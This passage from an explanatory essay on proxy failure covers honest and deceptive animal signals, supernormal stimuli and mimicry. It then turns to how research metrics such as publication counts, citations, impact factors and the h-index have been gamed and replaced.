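The field evidence for the handicap principle is weak. Számadó and colleagues point to studies that did not find what the principle predicts in the examples its supporters favour, such as peacocks' trains, deer antlers and the bowers of bowerbirds. They also cite Malte Andersson's 1982 experiment on the tails of male widowbirds as evidence that long tails are profitable investments and not wasteful handicaps. That conclusion seems hasty, since Zahavi also expected ornamented males to attract more females.

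Számadó and colleagues propose replacing the handicap principle with a "signalling trade-off theory", in which signals are honest when agents of different quality face different trade-offs and dishonest when they face the same ones. In *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, István Zachar, one of the three researchers, told the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that people should ask what a particular person would have to give up to fake the signal.

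This view also accounts for deception. An animal close to death has little future to protect, so it has less to lose by exaggerating its display. In the worked example, this corresponds to a lower cost for the weak agent. Many studies find that animals close to death invest more in reproduction, though others don't.

But the proposal is very broad. It implies that suitable trade-offs should exist in every honest communication system where interests conflict, and infinitely many trade-off functions would produce honesty. Unless researchers measure the benefits and costs of exaggeration independently, they could always infer the right trade-off from a signal's honesty.

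### Signals that cannot be faked

A signal may also be reliable because a weak agent can't produce it. Biologists call this an index signal. The usual example is the roar of a red deer stag. The roar's pitch structure depends on the length of the stag's vocal tract, which in turn depends on his size. Spence had used the word "index" for attributes such as height, which he found uninteresting because a job applicant can't change them.

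In practice, it is hard to tell whether an animal is unable to fake a signal or could fake it but would lose by doing so. A small stag, for example, might be able to lower its roar but lose more than it gained. Számadó and colleagues add that a physical constraint is only part of an explanation, because we still have to ask why evolution has not removed it.

Harris distinguishes two possible explanations of an index signal. Producing more of the signal may be very costly and remain so, or something unrelated to cost may fix its level. To establish the second explanation, a biologist would have to identify what limits the signal and show that this limit is unrelated to the cost of production. The difference matters for a treadmill because a less costly way to produce the signal would undermine only the first kind of signal.

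### When the cost of a signal changes

Most signalling models treat the cost of an extra unit of signal as fixed. John and colleagues expect agents to look for less costly ways to produce the signal, so they see instability where earlier theorists saw stable honesty. Harris compares the two views using three rates: how fast receivers change their preference, how fast signallers increase their investment, and how fast the cost of an extra unit falls.

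Costly signals can be stable if receivers' preferences change fastest and the cost hardly changes, because receivers then abandon an inflated signal before it spreads. The handicap models assume something like this. Even then, a treadmill can arise if receivers misperceive signals.

If the cost of a signal falls faster than investment in it rises, the cost no longer limits the signal. Even a costly signal will then eventually inflate, and receivers will have to replace it, unless investment can increase only very slowly for some other reason.

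If receivers change their preference slowly, inflated signals persist. Harris points out that this slows the treadmill. A slow treadmill can therefore be a bad sign, because the regulator may still be using a proxy that no longer works.

Harris's framework classifies the assumptions of existing models, and Harris notes that nobody has yet modelled a falling cost directly. The framework has a single cost for the signal, whereas the worked example depends on how the cost differs between strong and weak agents. When the cost halves for both, the signal inflates but remains honest.

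That result depends on the signal having no upper limit. Suppose no agent can produce more than 4 units, perhaps because a bird with a longer tail couldn't fly. With costs of 1 and 3 per unit, a threshold of 3 works. If both costs halve, the threshold has to be above 4, which no agent can reach. At very high costs, such as 100 and 300 per unit, useful thresholds lie between 0.02 and 0.06 units, and a female may not be able to see such small differences.

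Harris, Daon and Nanjundiah (2020) simulated mate choice in *The role of signaling constraints in defining optimal marginal costs of reliable signals*. They found that constraints on producing and perceiving signals, which apply to good and poor males alike, affect the range of costs over which a signal is informative. Females in the simulation prefer informative signals, so selection favours signals with costs in that range. Whether costlier signals do better depends on which constraints a model includes. Harris and colleagues think this explains why Zahavi and later theorists reached different conclusions.

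### Claws, gifts and feathers

Fiddler crabs show how an animal can produce the same signal with less investment. The male has one enormous claw, which he waves at females and uses in fights. If he loses it, he grows another that can be just as long but is lighter and weaker. Patricia Backwell and colleagues reported in 2000 that other crabs seem unable to tell the difference by sight. Penn and Számadó cite their study as evidence against the assumption that signals are usually honest. A rival could find out by fighting, but that is risky, which may be why claw length persists as a proxy.

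In some spiders, females can correct for a deceptive signal after mating begins. Male nursery web spiders offer females an insect wrapped in silk, but some wrap inedible remains instead. In 2011, Maria Albo and colleagues gave males real prey, a worthless item or nothing. Males with worthless gifts were about as likely to mate as males with real ones, and more likely than males with no gift. But females ended matings with these males sooner, so the males transferred less sperm. The wrapped gift fails as a proxy when the female accepts a mate, but the length of the mating works as a second check.

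Tanagers are the clearest parallel to McCoy and Haig's imaginary red birds. Birds can't make the carotenoid pigments that colour many red and yellow feathers and must get them from food, so biologists have often treated these colours as honest signs of condition. In 2021 McCoy and colleagues compared males and females of the tanager genus *Ramphocelus* and found that pigment alone could not account for the males' appearance. The two sexes had similar carotenoids, but the males' feathers also had microscopic structures that trap or redirect light and make the colours look richer.

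This shows that males can look redder without more pigment, but not that this misleads females. If the structures enhance every male's colour by the same proportion, the best-fed males will still look the reddest. To show that the signal has become less honest, researchers would have to find that the structures help males in poor condition more than males in good condition.

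## Exaggerated stimuli and mimicry

A female bird that prefers redder males is following a rule of thumb that works well enough on the males she normally meets, but anything else that fits the rule can trigger the same response. Biologists use the term *supernormal stimulus* for an artificial or exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural object. Some of these cues are accidental, and others come from a different species that profits from the response.

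### Gull chicks and a striped rod

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at the red spot near the tip of its parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. The biologist Niko Tinbergen offered chicks cardboard heads to find out which features of the bill mattered. In 1950 Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked even more at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the end, although it looked little like a gull.

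Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking response in Lesser Black-backed Gull chicks Larus fuscus*, found the same effect in a related species. Nine incubator-hatched chicks each saw a similar rod and six cardboard heads with normal or rearranged markings, and they pecked most at the rod. In another test, young chicks pecked about as often at a flat cardboard head (17.3 times in 30 seconds) as at a real one (17.1 times). Heavier chicks, which were probably older, pecked more at the real head and less at the cardboard one. The chicks' rule for what to peck seems to be crude at hatching and to improve with experience.

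Nobody has fully explained why the rod attracts chicks. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that a chick crouching in the nest first sees the bill from an angle that makes it look thin, but Ross-Smith's experiments gave this little support. Her chicks tended to choose food that was red, thin or striped, so the rod may attract them partly because it looks like food. If so, it is not simply an exaggerated bill. Ross-Smith also could not rule out that the response is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

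Tinbergen is also famous for showing that chicks prefer a red spot to spots of other colours, but in the data he published in 1948, chicks pecked more at a black spot. He attributed this to having shown the red-spotted model more often than the others, and later adjusted the figures. Tinbergen had left his data sheets at Leiden, and Carel ten Cate, a biologist there, found that successive accounts of the experiment drifted further and further from the original data. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, recalls that students on one of his courses suggested repeating the experiment.

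ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran it both as Tinbergen had done it and as he later described it. When they showed the red spot more often than the others, it was not the favourite, because chicks lost interest in it. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the other models kept their order. Tinbergen's correction was about right, although he had never carried out the experiment he described. The dispute concerns the colour of the spot and leaves the result with the striped rod untouched.

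### Beetles on beer bottles

The best-known supernormal stimulus outside the laboratory is a short brown Australian beer bottle. In observations published in 1983, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded bottles. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) reports that they then placed four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it. They found one male that held on while ants bit its genitals.

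The males fly in search of females, which stay on the ground. Females are large and brown with dimpled wing cases, and the bottles had small bumps near the base that reflected light in a similar way. Scientific American's *IgNobel prize winner the beetle and the beer bottle* uses the older term "supernormal releaser" for the bottle. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, since the trial with four bottles did not offer males a live female for comparison. The trial shows that bottles attract and hold males, which harms them because their adult lives are short. Whether the bottles harmed the beetle population is unknown.

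### Why rules overshoot

Suppose larger, shinier females lay more eggs. A male that always heads for the largest, shiniest brown object will then do well. Natural selection can correct males' responses only to objects they encounter. Before people made bottles, males didn't encounter shiny brown objects several times the size of a female, so a male that would have ignored one had no advantage over a male that would have mounted it.

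Learning can produce a similar bias. *Peak shift discrimination learning as a mechanism of signal evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes *peak shift* as a "directional, but limited" preference for, or avoidance of, unusual stimuli in animals that have learned to tell two stimuli apart. The psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed an explanation in 1937. Reward makes an animal more likely to respond to the rewarded stimulus and, to a lesser extent, to similar ones. Lack of reward has the opposite effect around the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's response depends on the difference between these two effects.

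Suppose an animal gets food after a signal of strength 5 and nothing after a signal of strength 3. In the table, the attraction falls by 1 for each step away from 5, and the inhibition falls by 2 for each step away from 3.

| Strength of signal | Attraction | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The animal responds most to a signal of strength 6, which it has never encountered, because 6 is still close to the rewarded signal and further from the unrewarded one. The response declines at higher strengths. Peak shift can therefore explain a preference for mild exaggeration, but not a response that keeps growing as the signal gets stronger.

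A response is more likely to keep growing when the signal varies in intensity. Ghirlanda (2002) reviewed experiments on how animals respond to unfamiliar stimuli, and concluded that a change in intensity affects behaviour differently from a change in shape or pitch, for example. The difference begins in the sense organs, where a louder sound excites the same receptors more strongly but a higher-pitched one excites different receptors. An animal that has learned to respond to a moderately loud sound may therefore respond even more to a very loud one.

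An open-ended preference can be harmless as long as nature limits the options. In *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020) studied a small cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika that shelters and breeds in empty snail shells. They gave 80 fish a choice of seven 3D-printed shells that differed, depending on the test, in overall size, length, width of the opening or number of holes. In the size test, the shells ranged from three standard deviations below the wild average to three above it. The fish's preferred size was, on average, 2.6 standard deviations above the wild average.

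Wild shells average 43.2 mm in length with a standard deviation of 5.8 mm, so a shell three standard deviations above average is 60.6 mm long. The longest of the 113 wild shells that Bose and colleagues measured was 60.0 mm. The fish therefore preferred shells near the upper limit of what the lake contains. This preference is probably useful, since a longer shell lets a fish retreat further from a predator. It would become harmful only if someone added shells so large that predators could follow the fish inside, and Bose and colleagues did not test such sizes.

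A rule that fails outside its usual range is an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and choosing the highest-scoring candidate makes the problem worse. If there are 99 female beetles and one bottle, a male that mates with the first passable object he finds has a 1% chance of choosing the bottle, while a male that inspects all 100 and picks the largest and shiniest always chooses it. Without the bottle, the second male would have done better than the first.

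### Does the bottle count as proxy failure?

The bottle clearly meets one of John and colleagues' two conditions for proxy failure, complexity, because a glassworks can make a large, shiny brown object that isn't a beetle. It does not meet the other, that agents gain or lose depending on the proxy. Attracting beetles doesn't lead to more bottles like it, and nobody designed the bottle to attract them.

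John and colleagues do leave some room for such cases. They expect even random changes in the environment, with no reward like the Hanoi bounty steering them, to separate proxy from goal, as the bottle did. Biologists call it *evolutionary mismatch* when a behaviour that was once adaptive becomes harmful because the environment has changed.

The extremal form fits because the male selects on the proxy, and this leads him to the bottle. But his choice doesn't make bottles more common or more like females, so it exposes a weakness in his rule without creating pressure to exploit it.

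If males evolved to check for a female's scent before mounting, bottles wouldn't evolve to smell like females. A single correction would solve the problem, so there would be no treadmill. There is no treadmill with the cichlids either, because they choose among the shells of dead snails. As Bose and colleagues note, their preference for large shells can't affect how living snails evolve.

Unlike a cardboard spot, a real gull can benefit from the response to its bill, which can create pressure to grow a larger spot. When researchers enlarged the red bill spot of one yellow-legged gull in a pair in *Families on the spot* (2009), its partner doubled its effort in feeding the chicks. A gull that grew a larger spot without being in better condition might therefore get more help from its mate.

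### Frogs and older preferences

Sometimes a receiver's bias exists before any signaller takes advantage of it. A male túngara frog attracts females with a whine, to which he can add one or more short "chucks". Females prefer calls with chucks, especially the low-pitched chucks of larger males. The part of the female's ear that detects chucks is most sensitive to frequencies below that of the average chuck. A closely related species has the same tuning, although its males never evolved chucks. This suggests that the tuning came first and that males who happened to add a chuck benefited from it.

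According to Tarano and Ryan (2002), this explanation requires females to have the preference both in the species with the trait and in related species without it. They tested another frog in the group and found no such preference for the calls of other species. Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls*, reconstructed the frogs' family tree. The reconstruction indicates that both the chuck and the preference arose several times, and it did not support the earlier accounts of sensory exploitation. Ron also found that females do not always prefer the call that stimulates their senses more. The brain can weigh the signal differently from the ear, so a match between ear and call is weak evidence on its own.

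Even if males exploited an older bias, females are not necessarily worse off. Larger males produce lower chucks, so a chuck's pitch indicates size. Pre-existing bias explains how a signal can spread before it indicates anything, but not whether it later becomes useful.

The sea lamprey may be a case where exploitation ended in an honest signal. As McCoy and Haig described, males attract females with a chemical that larvae also release. Larvae, however, also release large amounts of a second chemical. In *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*, Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024) found that females ready to spawn avoid the combination, which keeps them from mistaking larvae for males. Females still migrating upstream don't avoid it. They have kept the old response, which helps them find a suitable river by the smell of larvae.

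The frogs' contest has a different limit, which comes from how females compare calls. They judge the ratio of chucks, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Females can place limits on evolution of attractive features in males* (2011). Going from one chuck to two doubles the number, but going from five to six adds only a fifth. Each extra chuck therefore makes less difference to a female, so escalation slows even though the females' standard stays the same.

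Frog-eating bats hunt by the same calls and, like female frogs, compare the number of chucks by ratio. Each extra chuck therefore adds less to a male's risk than the last, just as it adds less to his appeal, so bats can't be what stops males from adding more. As third parties, bats make calling more dangerous without making the call less informative to females. Other third parties send false signals.

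### Lures and false answers

The jellyfish *Olindias formosus* has fluorescent tips on its tentacles. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* reports experiments in which young rockfish were strongly attracted to the tips and attacked them, and interprets this as a response to a supernormal stimulus. The fish may be making much the same mistake as the beetle. But a jellyfish that attracts more fish gets more to eat, so any inherited improvement in the lure can spread, which was not true of the bottle.

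In *aggressive mimicry*, a predator or parasite resembles something its victim seeks. In *Batesian mimicry*, named after the naturalist Henry Walter Bates, a harmless species resembles a dangerous or distasteful one. In *Vavilovian mimicry*, named after the Russian plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov, a weed resembles a crop. In each case, an organism uses a cue to tell things apart, and the mimic displays that cue.

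| Regulator | What it needs to identify | Cue | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male *Photinus* firefly | A female of his species | A flash after the right delay | Female *Photuris* firefly |
| Predator of snakes | Venomous coral snakes | Red, yellow and black rings | Harmless kingsnake |
| Nesting tawny-flanked prinia | Its own eggs | Colour and markings | Cuckoo finch |
| Rice farmer | Rice seedlings | Upright growth | Barnyard grass |

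A male *Photinus* firefly flashes as he flies, and a female on the ground answers after a delay typical of her species. The male then flies down to her. James Lloyd, an entomologist, discovered in the 1960s that females of another genus, *Photuris*, give the same answer and eat the males that come. In 1975 Lloyd reported that *Photuris versicolor* females could adjust their answers to suit males of several species, and that they seldom answered more than ten males without catching one. Thomas Eisner and colleagues showed in 1997 that the females also absorb bitter steroids from their prey, and that these protect them against spiders.

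The *Photinus* species can't easily escape by changing the code that the predator exploits. A female that answered after an unusual delay would get no mates, because the males of her own species wouldn't recognise her, and a male that looked for a new delay would find no mates either. A peahen can't safely ignore long tails for much the same reason.

### How common can a mimic become?

Trusting a signal can be sensible even if it is often false. Suppose a share *m* of answers come from predators, and a male gains *B* by approaching a real female and loses *C* on average by approaching a predator. He gains on average by approaching as long as (1 − *m*)*B* > *mC*, or equivalently *m* < *B*/(*B* + *C*).

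Suppose a mating is worth 1, a male that survives can expect three more matings, and a predator catches one in ten of the males she answers. Then *C* is 0.3, and males gain on average by approaching as long as predators give less than 77% of the answers. If the predator caught every male she answered, *C* would be 3 and the limit would fall to 25%. A clumsy predator can therefore be much more common than a deadly one before males do better by ignoring the signal.

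The same reasoning applies in reverse to a predator deciding whether to attack a brightly ringed snake. If eating a harmless snake brings a benefit of 1 and a venomous bite does a harm of 20, the predator gains on average by attacking only when more than 95% of the ringed snakes are harmless. If the dangerous species merely tasted bad, a harm of 1, the predator would gain when more than half were harmless. A very dangerous species can therefore protect many more mimics than a mildly unpleasant one.

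Batesian mimicry limits its own spread because it benefits mimics less as they become more common. A rare mimic does well because most of the animals with its colours really are dangerous. As mimics multiply, predators have less reason to avoid those colours. The number of mimics can settle at the point where looking dangerous no longer gives them any net advantage. The warning signal is less reliable than it would be without mimics, but it still works.

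Field evidence from the south-eastern United States supports part of this. In 2001 David Pfennig and colleagues put out clay snakes and found that predators avoided the ringed pattern only where coral snakes live. Coral snakes died out in the Sandhills of North Carolina around 1960, and Christopher Akcali and Pfennig reported in 2014 that the scarlet kingsnakes there had since come to resemble coral snakes more closely.

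The frequency of coral snakes can explain this apparent paradox. Where they are common, a predator should avoid anything that looks remotely like one, so a rough copy is safe. A predator can risk attacking doubtful cases where coral snakes are rare, and only the most precise copies escape. The change should be temporary, since predators have no reason to go on avoiding a snake that no longer exists. Until they stop, the mimics become more precise while their pattern becomes a less reliable sign of danger.

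### Eggs with signatures

Receivers can't always respond to mimics by ignoring the signal. A nesting bird, for example, has to incubate some eggs. Brood parasites exploit this by laying in the nests of other species, whose young often die as a result. The host can reject eggs that look foreign, but the parasite's eggs then evolve to look like the host's.

The tawny-flanked prinia, a small African bird, defends itself against the cuckoo finch by laying eggs with markings that work as a signature. Each female's eggs have a consistent colour and pattern, but these vary widely between females, with white, blue, red or olive backgrounds and a variety of spots and scribbles. In 2010 Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens showed that prinias use differences in both colour and pattern to reject foreign eggs. The cuckoo finch does not match its egg to a particular nest, so its success depends largely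 on luck.

The contest continues because an egg colour's advantage depends on how common it is. If 80 of every 100 prinias lay blue eggs and 20 lay red, and each rejects eggs that don't match its own, a blue parasitic egg survives in 80 nests and a red one in only 20. Parasites that lay blue eggs therefore spread. Red-laying prinias can then recognise almost every parasitic egg, while blue-laying ones are fooled, so red becomes more common among the hosts. Eventually, parasites that lay red eggs do better. A prinia with an entirely new colour does best of all, until parasites evolve to match it.

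Spottiswoode and Stevens tested this idea in 2012 on eggs collected over about 40 years in one area of Zambia. They used models of bird vision to measure how the eggs would look to the birds. Both species' eggs had become more diverse in colour over that time, as one would expect if hosts kept evolving new colours and parasites kept copying them. Most treadmills have left no such direct record, so researchers have to infer their history from living species.

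David Lahti's 2005 study of village weavers helps to show that the parasite caused the hosts to change, which old eggs can't show on their own. People had taken these African birds to Mauritius and Hispaniola more than a century earlier, and neither island has a cuckoo that mimics their eggs. Without an exploiter, the eggs' signatures had begun to decay, as different females' eggs became more alike and each female's own eggs became less consistent.

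The parasite may currently be at a disadvantage. In 2022 Spottiswoode and colleagues found that cuckoo finches inherit the colour and pattern of their eggs only from their mothers. This lets a family line specialise in one host but prevents the birds from combining colours from both parents. Prinias inherit these traits from both parents, and some lay olive-green eggs that the cuckoo finch doesn't match. A treadmill can slow down or stop because one side runs out of variation, even if the incentive to cheat is just as strong.

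Many hosts that inspect eggs carefully will still feed a chick that looks nothing like their own. In 1998, Nicholas Davies and colleagues showed that a single common cuckoo chick calls fast enough to sound like a whole brood of hungry reed warblers. The call is a supernormal stimulus that exploits the host's rule for how much food to bring.

Arnon Lotem suggested in 1993 why such hosts don't learn to recognise their chicks. A young bird can learn what its eggs look like from its first clutch, because even a parasitised nest usually contains some of its own. But a newly hatched cuckoo throws everything else out of the nest, so a host parasitised in its first year would learn that its chicks look like cuckoos and would reject its real chicks for the rest of its life. That would be worse for the host than accepting every chick. The parasite can therefore prevail at the chick stage even while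 hosts and parasites continue to evolve against each other at the egg stage.

### Weeds that pass for crops

Vavilovian mimicry requires a model (the crop), a mimic (the weed) and an operator that separates them. The operator can be a farmer, a machine or, as John and colleagues note, a herbicide. For example, false flax, a weed of flax fields, evolved seeds that travelled about as far as flax seeds when farmers winnowed the crop, so farmers sowed them with the flax the next year. The seeds did not have to look like flax seeds, because winnowing sorts seeds by how they move through the air.

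The best genetic evidence comes from barnyard grass in Chinese rice fields. Wild barnyard grass tends to sprawl, while rice seedlings grow upright, so a farmer weeding by hand spares the weeds that look like rice. In 2019, Ye and colleagues compared the genomes of mimetic and non-mimetic barnyard grass from the Yangtze basin. They estimated that the mimics split off about 1,000 years ago from a small number of ancestors. They also found signs of selection in stretches of DNA containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's form, including *LAZY1*, which influences how far the stems lean outward.

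Although genomic data can't identify who did the selecting, hand weeding explains the resemblance much better than, say, a general benefit of growing upright in wet soil. The resemblance is closest in seedlings, which is when farmers weed, and it involves the feature they can see. A general benefit would not be limited to the seedling stage.

Weeding more carefully achieves little once the weed and crop seedlings look nearly identical. Some Indian farmers instead planted rice with purple leaves, so that green wild rice would stand out. Wild rice crosses readily with cultivated rice, and within a few years it had purple leaves too. Herbicides separate weeds from crops by their chemical tolerance rather than their appearance, but barnyard grass has since evolved resistance to many of them. Each method can work for years before weeds adapt, so researchers who run a short study might mistake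 a treadmill for a settled system.

### The exploiter nobody meant to reward

By John and colleagues' definition, a weed is one of the farmer's agents, even though the farmer is trying to kill it. The definition is consistent, but it groups the weed with agents that are evaluated on purpose, such as the peacocks a peahen chooses among or the students a university grades. The farmer never set out to deal with barnyard grass. It gets the reward because the farmer's test applies to whatever is in the field.

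The regulator may also learn little from its mistakes. A firefly that flies to a *Photuris* female dies before it can learn to be more careful. A reed warbler that learned to recognize its chicks from a nest with a cuckoo in it would mistake the cuckoo for its own young. In such cases, only selection over generations can correct the error.

Honest signallers can help the regulator resist mimicry. A prinia and its offspring both benefit if the egg is easy to recognise, so prinias can defend themselves by changing the genuine signal as well as the standard for accepting it. This isn't possible when the only signallers are peacocks that each gain by exaggerating. If a mimic can produce the cue as easily as an honest signaller, demanding more of the cue doesn't help, and the genuine signal has to change, as it does in prinias.

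The smugglers who brought rat tails into Hanoi were outsiders of this sort. The city meant to pay for killing its own rats, but it paid the same one cent for a tail from elsewhere in Tonkin. Changing the size of the bounty would not have helped officials tell the tails apart. They would have needed a mark that only a Hanoi rat could carry.

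## Research metrics and their successive replacement

Academic research is a good place to look for a treadmill because there are dated records of its papers, its citations and many of the rules that reward them. The goal is good research, the regulators are funders and universities, and the agents are researchers, departments and journals.

| Measure | What it counts | A way to raise it without better research | Actual or proposed correction |
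|---|---|---|---|
| Publication count | Papers | Split one study into several papers | Give more credit for better journals |
| Citation count | References to a researcher's papers in other papers | Cite oneself or trade citations | Ignore self-citations |
| Journal impact factor | Recent citations per article in a journal | Press authors to cite the journal | Withdraw the journal's impact factor |
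| h-index | Papers with many citations each | Join long author lists | Divide citations among authors |
| Alternative metrics | Downloads, views and online mentions | Promote papers with automated accounts | Rely more on expert judgement |

### Paying for papers in Australia

In the 1990s the Australian government began distributing some of its university research money by formula. Universities started reporting their publications in 1993, and the government added publication counts to the formula in 1995, without adjusting for quality. In *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, Linda Butler (2004) calculated that an article was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002.

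Butler sorted journals into four groups by how often their articles were cited, then compared Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group in 1989–93 and 1996–2000. Their share rose by 28% in the most-cited group, 15% in the second, 55% in the third and 100% in the least-cited. Hospitals and government research agencies, which the formula didn't cover, showed no such turning point. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra output, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before. This is good evidence that the formula led universities to publish more.

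It is less clear that research got worse. Butler, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that Australia had dropped from sixth to tenth of 11 countries in citation impact, but the drop occurred between 1988 and 1993, before publications affected funding. *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom, 2017) used longer time series and concluded that Australian research had improved in both quantity and quality. Butler replied that universities had responded before the policy formally began, according to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019). She added that output in high-impact journals had also grown, but more slowly than in low-impact ones.

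The disagreement may partly reflect the difference between total and average impact. Suppose universities publish 100 papers in each of the four groups of journals, with 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations per paper respectively. If output then grows by Butler's four percentages, total citations rise by 33%, from 1,500 to 1,994, while the average per paper falls by 11%, from 3.75 to 3.33. Whether that is a failure depends on if the government wanted more influential research in total or better papers on average. The example can't settle the dispute, because van den Besselaar and colleagues maintain that quality rose too.

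Norway also paid universities for publications, but it paid more for those in a higher tier of journals. *Science of science* (2022) describes a comparison of the two countries by Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, who found neither a fall in impact nor a shift to lower-impact journals in Norway. A fairly simple change to the proxy seems to have avoided the problem.

### Citations in Italy

Citations were supposed to show whether anyone found a paper useful. After a 2010 reform, Italian scientists who wanted a professorship first had to qualify in a national procedure. In its first round, a candidate normally had to beat the median professor at the relevant rank on two of three measures: articles, citations and the h-index. The citation counts included self-citations.

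Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for gaming at the national level by measuring the percentage of citations to a country's papers that came from papers with an author in the same country. This measure captures self-citations as well as "citation clubs", whose members agree to cite one another and which a check on individual self-citations would miss.

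Italy's figure rose by 1.8 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, a rise similar to that in comparable countries. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.3 points, from about 22% to 31%, while the figures for the other ten countries in the study rose by an average of 3.6 points. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields.

Baccini and colleagues considered two innocent explanations. International collaboration can raise the figure, but Italy's level of collaboration showed no unusual increase. Italian researchers might also have moved into narrower, more national topics, but they would have had to do so in most fields at about the same time. The rise began around 2010, slightly before the new rules took effect. The rules could still explain this early rise, because researchers cite papers they have already published, so a change in their behaviour also affects the figures for earlier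 years.

National figures can't show who was responsible, but Baccini and colleagues cite a study by Marco Seeber and others, which found that scientists who needed the qualification significantly increased their self-citations. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that the rules changed how Italian scientists cited.

Baccini and Petrovich (2023) extended the work to 50 countries in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*. Domestic citation rates fell in most of them, but 12 countries, including Italy, Indonesia and Russia, had anomalous trends. All 12 had policies that directly or indirectly rewarded citations. This is weaker evidence than the Italian case because Baccini and Petrovich started from the anomalies and then looked for policies that could explain them.

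### Impact factors and citation trading

A journal's impact factor is the number of citations in one year to its articles from the previous two years, divided by the number of those articles. Eugene Garfield devised it to compare journals, but universities came to use it to judge the people who published in them.

Editors can raise a journal's impact factor by pressing authors to cite the journal. The company that published impact factors responded by excluding journals with extreme rates of self-citation. In 2012 Phil Davis, who writes about scholarly publishing, described a way around that check, which was to place the citations in another journal. A review article in *Medical Science Monitor* had 490 references, of which 445 were to *Cell Transplantation*, all to papers from the two years that counted toward its impact factor. The company later began excluding journals for this too, calling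 it "citation stacking".

The impact factor also depends on what counts as an article. In a commentary on the paper by John and colleagues, Jakob Kapeller and colleagues point out that commentaries like theirs would lower the journal's impact factor if the database classified them as full articles.

### The h-index and physics

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 to combine output and citations in one number. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. A few well-placed self-citations can raise it. A researcher with eight highly cited papers and three with exactly ten citations each has an h-index of 10. If they cite those three in a new paper, their h-index rises to 11.

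*The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) tests the h-index against scientific awards. For each year, it ranks 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of four fields by h-index and by awards. It compares the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they have no overall association. In physics, tau stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average across all four fields and two databases fell less, from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

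Highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, and the h-index gives every co-author full credit for a paper's citations. Koltun and Hafner recommend *h-frac*, which divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index. A physicist with 100 papers that each have 1,000 authors and 1,000 citations has an h-index of 100 but an h-frac of 1. Across the four fields, h-frac's average correlation with awards was 0.32 in 2019.

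The h-index's correlation with scientific awards declined after the index was introduced, which is consistent with Goodhart's law but doesn't show that researchers added authors to raise their scores. Papers from experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, which began its main research programme in 2010, list thousands of people each and would probably have done so without an h-index. Giant collaborations don't fully explain the decline, however, because Koltun and Hafner found that it persisted when they excluded researchers who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper.

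The results also do not show how well h-frac would work as a target, because institutions had not rewarded it on any scale. If they did, researchers would gain by leaving junior colleagues off their papers.

### Agreements to count less

Alternative metrics, or altmetrics, count downloads, views and social media mentions. They measure kinds of attention that citations do not, but attention is a weak indicator of quality.

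Two agreements went further and called for institutions to rely less on numbers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, recommends that they not use journal impact factors to judge individual papers or researchers. The agreement behind the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), published in 2022, commits its signatories to base assessment primarily on expert judgement and calls on them to abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index.

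An institution that acts alone faces the same difficulty as Princeton did with grades. When Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would drop the impact factor from hiring and promotion, 171 Dutch academics signed a letter against the country's wider reforms, arguing in part that young Dutch researchers would find it harder to compete internationally. Borji (2025), in *How good is the h-index?*, writes that the h-index is still widely used and still directly influences access to funding.

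### Papers and citations for sale

Researchers who need publications can also buy them from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce fabricated or poor papers and sell places on the author list. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill publications in the past 20 years. *Fake publications in biomedical science* estimates that 5.8% of biomedical papers in 2023 were fake, or about 107,800, which is 19 times the number of retractions in the field that year. The size of the industry seems uncertain, since the first paper puts the mills' earnings at tens of millions of dollars a year and the second calls them a billion-dollar industry.

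Paper mills exploited special issues because guest editors choose the papers, so a mill can place many fakes through one compromised editor. Many fakes appeared in special issues from the publisher Hindawi. After buying Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers and closed 19 journals over two years.

Researchers can also buy citations. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes "citation mills" that raise citation counts for a fee, often through networks of papers that cite one another. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues tested this market by creating a fictional researcher and buying 50 citations for $300.

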